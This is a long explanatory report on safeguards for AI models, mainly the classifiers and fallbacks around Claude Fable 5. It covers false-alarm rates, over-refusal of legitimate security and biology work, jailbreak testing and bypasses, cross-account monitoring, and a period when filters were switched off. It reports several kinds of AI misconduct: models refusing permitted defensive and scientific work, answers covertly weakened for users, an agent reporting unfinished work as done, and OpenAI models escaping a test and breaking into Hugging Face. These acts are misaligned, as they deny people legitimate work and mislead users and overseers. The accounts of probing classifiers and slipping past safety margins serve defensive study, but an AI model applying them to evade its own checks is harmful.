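Rules can block useful work along with attacks, so the number of completed tasks matters as much as the number of blocked attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes rules look less restrictive than they are, because 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks can be fully planned in advance. In *AgentDyn*'s own 60 tasks, the agent learns what it has to do along the way. For example, a shop's checkout page might require the agent to log in with a code sent by email. Reading email wasn't part of the original request, so a plan or list of tools based on that request may exclude it.

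The table gives the share of tasks agents completed when not under attack. The AgentDojo figures come from *AgentSys* (2026) and the others from Li and colleagues.

| Benchmark and model | No rules | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | not given | 30.0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% |

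Progent reduced successful attacks on the GPT-4o agent in AgentDyn from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also eliminated most of the agent's useful work. Li and colleagues found that the model struggled to set permissions accurately when an agent had many tools, and the mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked nearly everything. CaMeL allowed no attacks, but it also completed no tasks, so its result is little evidence of security. The agents also had instructions not to ask the user for confirmation. Both systems might have completed more tasks if a user had been available to approve extra steps.

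Reports on CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo disagree. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while *AgentSys* reports fewer than half as many. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for Progent. The researchers had to adapt both systems to their test setup, which may have affected these results. The choice of model probably matters too, since CaMeL needs one that can write a correct program before seeing any of the data.

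The more recent *Kairos* (2026), which describes a system that also enforces security outside the model, suggests that strict enforcement doesn't have to reduce task completion so much. On open-ended tasks, the system completed 51.7% without an attack, compared with 53.3% for an unprotected agent, and 1.7% of attacks succeeded. But under attack, it completed only 37.1% of users' tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection.

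### Rules for conversations

Before a fixed rule can be applied to ordinary conversation, something, usually a language model, has to turn the free text into facts. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. A language model first converts the user's message into a short standard phrase, so "Who should I vote for?" might become "ask about politics". If the developer has written a script for that phrase, the program follows it, for instance by having the bot say it can't answer. If no script matches, the language model decides what to do.

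The toolkit chooses the next step from a matching script deterministically. But if the model labels a political question "ask for advice", the script for politics never starts. The toolkit runs the labelling step at temperature 0, which makes the label more repeatable but not more accurate.

To block harmful requests, NeMo Guardrails prompts a language model with yes-or-no questions about the message and the answer, much as a guard model would be used. In a test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, these checks raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to about 99%, and they blocked 2% of harmless ones. These figures measure the model's judgment rather than the scripts. The toolkit's full process makes three model calls in sequence, and it took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary answer.

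Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply formal logic to a chatbot's statements. Suppose a company's policy grants parental leave after 12 months of employment. A language model turns the policy document into a logical rule with a variable for months worked. If the chatbot tells someone who has worked there for five months that they qualify, a model translates the exchange into "months worked = 5, eligible = true". A logic program then proves that this contradicts the rule. The proof is deterministic, but if the model mistakes "five months" for "five years", the program will find that the chatbot's answer is consistent with the policy.

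AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. This best-case figure measures factual accuracy, not harm. The checks return findings without blocking anything, and the developer's code then shows the answer, rewrites it or asks the user a question. The checks don't protect against prompt injection, and encoded text can prevent them from evaluating a message.

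AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives an example of what such a check can miss. A student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy accepts late work with a doctor's note and has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the check may find the statement valid.

### What a rule needs to know

Some safety requirements depend only on facts that a computer can look up. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that most agent benchmarks don't state requirements precisely enough to verify, but that when they do, simple rules can enforce many of the requirements without reducing the number of tasks completed. This result is more favourable than AgentDyn's, perhaps because the agents studied had narrow, well-defined jobs. The paper also concludes that some requirements still need a model's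 judgment.

Most decisions about harm in conversation are of that second kind. A database can supply an account balance or confirm that a manager has approved a payment, but it has no field for whether a paragraph would help someone build a bomb. An operator can write the rule "block the answer if it gives dangerous help", but a model then has to decide whether the answer gives such help. If the model recognises 95% of dangerous answers, the rule will block at most 95% of them, however reliably the program applies it.

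An operator can sometimes replace part of the judgment with a factual check. In the earlier fireworks example, a rule could require a verified pyrotechnics licence before the service gave out ignition values. A model would still have to recognise which questions were about ignition, and a stolen licence would pass the check.

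## False alarms and what happens after a block

Fixed rules and classifiers both block some harmless exchanges, and when harmful ones are rare, most of what they block may be harmless. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, ten of them harmful. Its check blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the rest. On average, it will block about 500 harmless exchanges and 9.5 harmful ones, so about 98% of its blocks are false alarms.

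If $h$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h(1-m)}{h(1-m) + (1-h)f}$$

If the check caught all ten harmful exchanges, the share of its blocks that are correct would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.005% would raise that share to 16%.

A low flag rate is a poor measure of how many harmful exchanges the check misses. In this example the rate is 0.051%, and it would only fall to 0.050% if the check missed all ten.

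The check makes about 53 false alarms for each harmful exchange it stops. That rate would be too high for a filter against swearing, but it could be well worth accepting for a filter against help with nerve agents if a false alarm delays someone by only a few minutes.

False alarms are also spread unevenly across topics. If 1% of the exchanges are about biology and all 500 false alarms occur there, the false positive rate for those 10,000 exchanges is 5%, a hundred times the overall rate. If each exchange carried the same independent risk, a biologist whose project takes 20 exchanges would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block.

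### Retrying after a wrongful block

Suppose a model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about drug doses 30% of the time. A nurse who asks three times, each time in a new conversation, has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer. If a separate, fixed check scores the question 0.75 and blocks anything above 0.7, the nurse never gets an answer. Repeating a request then fails for legitimate users as well as attackers. A model can also refuse a harmless question every time, but a fixed check that wrongly blocks a request will always block it.

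Rewording the question may lower its score. In Anthropic's apps, users can edit the message that caused the block and retry, which often helps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

Text the user didn't write can cause a block. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and the model's memory. If someone asks for a summary of a security report that quotes an exploit, the quote could trigger a block, and rewording the request wouldn't help.

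### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In April it had limited its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that new classifiers made a general release safe. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

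On earlier models, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company worried that well-funded groups might want help with risky research, and that models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

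Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity that the testers set up Opus 4.8 to answer whatever Fable 5 refused. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on these subjects.

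| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Office-work tasks | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis | All tasks in its index | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% |
| *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
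| *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are consistent. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, so a company's average can be low even when people in those fields can hardly use the model.

Vals AI also scored the model with every refusal counted as a failure. Its overall index, which covers mostly business tasks and coding, fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. Opus 4.8 had supplied the correct answers that were lost, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions.

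A fallback answer was usually better than no answer but worse than Fable 5's own. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks Opus 4.8 took over, though those tasks may also have been harder.

Anthropic had also made Fable 5 give weakened answers to users who asked for help developing advanced AI models, without telling them. It disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers protested within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

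Later that month Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide for 18 days. It returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not*.

### The August retraining

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules in the biology classifier's constitution, describing permitted uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and retrained the classifier. In early August, it announced that in its tests the new version had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

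People with everyday questions benefited most, such as those trying to understand a lab result, a symptom or a biology lesson. Health professionals could also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. For this reason, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

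The 85% figure combines all of Anthropic's products, so users of any one product may have seen a larger or smaller change. Anthropic installed the update in its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. A hospital that used Fable 5 through Bedrock would therefore have kept the old classifier for longer.

If the tests used similar traffic before and after the change, about 85% of biology fallbacks at launch involved requests that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer. This supports the company's description of the first classifier as blocking many requests that were almost certainly harmless.

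The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, but it would have let more harm through. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which is plausible given the new training data. To confirm this, an outsider would need to run both versions on the same harmful requests. Counting fallbacks wouldn't help, because harmful requests are so rare.

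Anthropic made a similar change for cybersecurity when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change rather than greater accuracy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and the previous version was not. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to write exploits for them, and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) still goes to an Opus model.

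Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. Counting those as failures lowered the score from 85% to 79%. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output on its index. The 4% figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks.

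### Refusing, stopping, falling back and verifying

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Anthropic uses all four of the responses below.

| Response | What a legitimate user loses | What a malicious user can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse before answering | The whole answer | Nothing from this model |
| Stop partway through | The rest of the answer, and money for the part already written | Any text that appeared before the stop |
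| Fall back to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models | Whatever the weaker model and its own checks allow |
| Loosen the checks for verified users | Time spent applying, or everything if they don't qualify | Full help, if they obtain a verified account |

Fallback gives an operator a reason to block more, because it makes false alarms less harmful, which lowers $F$ in the earlier formula for the threshold, $F/(F+M)$. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 0.001. If falling back is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.0001. This assumes that the weaker model can't give dangerous help itself. Opus models also have classifiers, so some requests are still refused.

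Stopping an answer partway is awkward for both the user and the operator. If the developer has set up a fallback model and their program streams the response, the fallback model continues from the partial answer, and the response marks where it took over. If the program waits for the complete response, the system discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again.

Safe-completion training, described earlier, is a different compromise. The main model leaves out the dangerous details but can still use its full ability for the rest of the answer, whereas a fallback replaces the main model even for the harmless parts.

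### Refusal signals and billing

Developers on Anthropic's API have to request a fallback, although it is on by default in the company's apps. Without it, their program receives the "refusal" signal described earlier, usually with one of five categories. Anthropic also uses the category to decide who pays when a block comes before any output.

| Category | What it covers | Charge for a block before any output |
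|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Malware, exploits and similar help | No |
| "bio" | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Requests to copy the model's internal reasoning into its answer | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests blocked before any output, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained to developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. By September it charged for such blocks in three categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the categories in which it measures few false positives, but doesn't give the figures. When a block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already written, whatever the category.

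At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked biology request of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents. An attacker who sends 100,000 of these requests pays $20,000. A researcher whose harmless request was blocked pays little, but may resent the charge more than the attacker does because the company made the mistake.

Many developers ask a model to fill in a form with fields for its reasoning and its answer. The reasoning field can trigger the classifier and cause a "reasoning_extraction" block. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the form.

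The developer has to request the fallback on every call, including calls by helper agents that the main agent starts. Otherwise, a blocked call ends in a plain refusal. The user also gets the original refusal if the weaker model is overloaded. For about an hour after a successful fallback, the API sends messages in that conversation straight to the weaker model, if those calls also request a fallback. This saves paying for attempts that would probably fail, but one false alarm can move a whole conversation to a weaker model.

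Switching models would normally make the customer pay to process the conversation again, but Anthropic gives a credit for this. At launch prices, storing a 100,000-token conversation for reuse on Opus 4.8 would have cost about 63 cents, and the credit reduced this to 5 cents.

### One model sold under different checks

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In June, both cost the same per token, but Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity classifiers lifted and was available only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic can offer both without training two models because the checks are separate from the model.

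Verified access addresses the problem in the earlier fireworks example, where users with opposite purposes sent the same words, because checking who the user is adds information that the request doesn't contain.

By September Anthropic had two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program loosened cybersecurity checks for defenders on some Opus and Sonnet models, and access to Mythos models was to follow. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, let its first participants use Mythos 5.1 for professional research with the model's other safeguards still in place. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

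Verification has its own drawbacks. Someone has to decide who qualifies, and a student, a small laboratory or a foreign hospital may find it hard to prove a legitimate need. Verification also has to happen in advance, because a company that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night can't wait for an application to be approved.

### Harm to legitimate work

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, faced such an emergency in July 2026, after an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the agent was running on OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code.

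Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The DeepLearning.AI article names Claude Opus and Fable as the models Hugging Face tried. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The switch also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

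*The safety penalty*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that safeguards slow down defenders while attackers choose models without them. Every refusal sends an analyst back to manual work, and the lost time matters during an attack. Talos says frontier models were once so much better than open-weight models that the delays were worth it, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning.

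Talos wants security teams to control their own safeguards and suggests four ways to do it:

- A team can run a model on its own hardware, which removes the provider's checks but requires money and specialist staff.
- It can rent computing capacity and install a model of its choice, although capacity without the provider's filters is often scarce.
- It can keep using a frontier model and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted model that it controls.
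- Several organisations in one industry can share a model, if they can agree on rules for its use.

The third suggestion reverses Anthropic's fallback by sending the refused request to a model with fewer restrictions. This option is probably the most practical for a team that needs a frontier model for most of its work. The article doesn't measure how often refusals occur or how much time teams lose to them, though it advises teams to start by measuring their own refusal rate. It says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face's account doesn't give the length of the delay.

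In a separate test for *Choose your fighter*, Cisco Talos asked models to examine about 80,000 simulated log records and decide whether they were real or synthetic. Safeguards blocked 21 of Fable 5's 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting, so Talos left the model out of its comparison. These blocks look like clear false alarms, because deciding whether log records are real is not an attack.

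Talos used an account in the Cyber Verification Program and concluded that even relaxed safeguards made Fable unusable for the test. That conclusion is doubtful because Anthropic's September description of the programme covers only Opus and Sonnet models, so the account may have had no effect on Fable's checks.

Ten attempts got through, although every attempt used the same records. In a task like this, the model chooses which files to open and what to write about them, so the classifier's input differs each time. Longer sessions may also have more chances to cross a threshold. Claude Sonnet 5 had no blocks or refusals at its two lowest reasoning settings, and one, four and five at the next three.

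Other complaints are less detailed. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users whose harmless sessions stopped mid-task. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes a company founder whose users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Such reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since people whose requests go through have no reason to complain.

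### False alarms from the model itself

Removing the classifiers wouldn't remove the false alarms, because models themselves also refuse harmless work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured this with 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They tested three models from 2024 and also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals.

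The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused some of the most useful tasks most often, including 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests about reading logs.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. But their refusals depended on more than these words. A classifier that used only the presence of such words or of a claim of authorisation could barely predict refusals (AUROC 0.57), while one that used a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning did much better (0.83).

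Telling the model that the work was authorised increased refusals. It refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. People may add such statements to their riskier requests, which would explain part of the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the statements and reran the prompts, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. If they reran only prompts that had been refused, as their description suggests, some of the drop came from sampling, since a model may answer a prompt it refused the first time.

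A user's claim to have permission is weak evidence, because an attacker can type the same words. This is an argument for verified access, where the provider checks the claim once and the user doesn't have to make it in the prompt. Verified access matters more for agents, whose instructions often state that they have permission to do security work. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may stop or, worse, report that it has finished the task.

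### Benchmarks for over-refusal

Several public tests measure how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest, described earlier, uses safe questions that sound dangerous. Campbell and colleagues list three others. OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, FORTRESS measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks, and CyberSecEval 2 includes a false refusal rate for cybersecurity, based on invented challenges. A test that measures both kinds of error is more informative, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on a test of over-refusal alone.

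Test designers choose questions near the boundary, so none of these scores measures the false positive rate an operator would see in its own traffic. Many tests also leave out the provider's classifiers. SecureBio's biology test of GPT-6 Astra covered the complete system, so it is closer to what customers experience.

Tests of scientific knowledge can also reveal over-refusal, though they weren't designed to. Vals AI recorded refusals on GPQA Diamond, whose questions few people would call dangerous. A student would consider most of these refusals false alarms, but Anthropic might classify some of the questions as dual-use and count those refusals as correct blocks. As with the guard-model benchmarks, the number of false alarms depends on whose policy defines what is harmless.

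### The argument over launching with broad checks

Anthropic blocked so much mainly because the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone. It estimates that waiting for a precise classifier would have held the model back by weeks or months. With a broad classifier, programmers and office workers could use the model immediately. Biologists still had Opus 4.8, the best Claude model generally available before the launch, so they were little worse off than before.

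The company also argues that missing a dangerous request is much worse than blocking a harmless one. It found in tests that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Skilled people can disguise such work as ordinary research, because the two often involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Blocking a wide margin around the dangerous topics catches more of these disguised requests.

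The harshest criticism at launch concerned the hidden restriction on AI research. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case of people who think AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that restricting these abilities to a few organisations slows science, including work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

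Anthropic was right to accept the objection to secrecy. Users who know about a block can rephrase the request, use another model or complain. If they unknowingly get a weakened answer instead, they may build on it, and the company won't hear about its false alarms. But making the restriction visible doesn't answer Howard or Neyshabur, who object to the restriction itself.

Anthropic can also be criticised for the order in which it introduced its measures. In June it said that some biomedical researchers would be able to join an access programme within weeks. It announced the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program on 1 September, nearly three months after the launch. If that programme had been ready in June, the broad block would have hindered professional researchers much less without giving the public any more access.

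Talos's objection that attackers can go elsewhere depends on how good the alternatives are. In cybersecurity, the alternatives are already useful, as Hugging Face found when it analysed a serious attack with an open-weight model. Blocking routine defensive work may therefore hinder defenders more than attackers. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5's help with biological weapons is not available elsewhere, a broad block is easier to justify in biology, at least until other models can provide similar help.

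## Where separate checks fail

A broad block is worth its false alarms only if it also stops attackers. It fails when someone finds a harmful request that the check misjudges, or when a request arrives by a route where the check doesn't run.

### What repeated verdicts reveal

A fixed check gives the same verdict on the same request every time, so simply resending a refused request doesn't work. But this consistency also makes each verdict reliable evidence of where the threshold lies. A sampled refusal is weaker evidence, because the model might have complied on the next try.

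*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that automated probing that saw only the classifiers' verdicts defeated classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

An operator could add some randomness to the threshold. A request just above the threshold would then pass on some tries, so resending the request would start to work again.

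### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around its cybersecurity classifiers. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Professional red-teaming organisations didn't find one for long agentic tasks either, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, whether or not the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

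The result with public techniques is the weakest evidence of these, since a developer can train its classifiers on known attacks. The bounty result is better evidence, but it sets only a loose limit. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 330 hours. The testers' skill also matters more than their hours. The institute's quick progress suggests that an expert team could succeed where a larger group of bounty hunters had not.

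Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could go back and try again whenever the system blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than earlier generally available models. However, one of the models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, had no classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests. Most of the tasks were also much simpler than real attacks.

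Government testers at the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found universal jailbreaks that beat earlier versions of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic used these to improve its filters. The company says it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect an attacker before they use one on a large scale.

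### A narrow bypass and its repair

The first widely reported bypass of Fable 5 came within days of its launch. According to Anthropic's account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

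Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained little from the bypass.

Anthropic attributes this to a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that seriously harmful requests score at least 0.8 and the operator sets the threshold at 0.4. An attacker who can lower any score by 0.2 can get a request through that would have scored 0.5, but the system still blocks one that would have scored 0.9, because it now scores 0.7. The margin starts to fail against an attacker who can lower scores by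 more than 0.4, the difference between the threshold and the lowest score for a seriously harmful request.

A wide margin thus gives more protection but causes more false alarms, and the repair had the same effect. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% applies only to that technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block the next one. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

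The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since worked with several partners to draft a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

A bypass rates 0 if it adds nothing to what existing tools can do, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe. Today the same output would rate 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would presumably rate 0 or close to it. The score depends on a judgment of what other tools can do, which is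 a good reason for someone other than the developer to assign it.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, disguising requests cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

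This loss of accuracy matters most for projects with many difficult steps, where a wrong answer at any step can ruin the result. But GPQA tests scientific reasoning, and the loss could be larger or smaller for practical laboratory advice. The protection also weakens as models improve, so an operator can't rely on it when releasing a stronger model. If a later model scored 95% and a disguise again removed half of its advantage over guessing, it would still score 60%, compared with 49% for Opus 4 under a disguise.

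### Looking across many requests

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't detect that the same person has sent thousands of suspicious ones. UK AISI recommends monitoring for patterns across many requests. It notes that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned, but that its own test accounts were exempt.

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and its errors are independent. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests would have 0.5 blocked on average, and only about one such user in 5,800 would have five or more blocked. An account with 50 blocks would stand out.

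A biologist might trigger the same number of blocks, however. In the earlier example where false alarms fell entirely on biology, 5% of harmless biology requests were blocked, or 50 per 1,000. A monitor that only counted blocks would ban the biologist along with the attacker. The monitor also has to check whether the requests look like ordinary research or like small changes to the same forbidden question.

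This kind of monitoring needs records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It says it will use the data only for safety, won't train models on it, will log every time a person looks at it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records should also help the company find false alarms. Customers lose some privacy, particularly businesses that would prefer their provider kept nothing.

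Bans and charges make probing more expensive. If an attack needs 100,000 blocked requests and the operator closes each account after 50, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which adds to the cost. Neither measure helps much against an attacker who already has a method that works, since their requests no longer trigger blocks. The operator may still find them in stored traffic, but only after the model has answered.

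### Layers that can fail together

Besides classifiers, Anthropic uses access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they have taken place. The idea is that a request that gets past one layer should meet another. How well this works depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes. If a classifier misses a share $m_1$ of harmful requests, and the main model answers a share $m_{2|1}$ of the ones the classifier missed, then the share that gets through both is

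$$m_{\text{both}} = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

Suppose the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and the model alone would answer 20% of all harmful requests. If these errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests get through. But whatever makes the classifier miss a request may also make the model more likely to answer it. If the model answers 60% of the requests that the classifier misses, 3% get through. Multiplying the two overall error rates would then underestimate the share of harmful requests that get through.

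Layers can also share a switch. In that case, one mistake turns off several of them at once.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic reported a failure of this kind in its *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026. The company gets some of its training data from outside vendors' workers, who converse with its models or rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

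The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have passed suspicious exchanges on for review, so offline monitoring couldn't make up for the missing classifiers. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the workers. Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red teamer.

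To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red teaming by others | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations might have had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

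That conclusion is reasonable, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved a closer look. A job as a red teamer would have been the best cover for an attacker, because asking harmful questions was part of the work. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. Reading all 378 would have taken little effort compared with reviewing 133 million exchanges.

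The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that it has missed similar gaps. Its February 2026 risk report had not considered the human feedback platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from very low in the original report.

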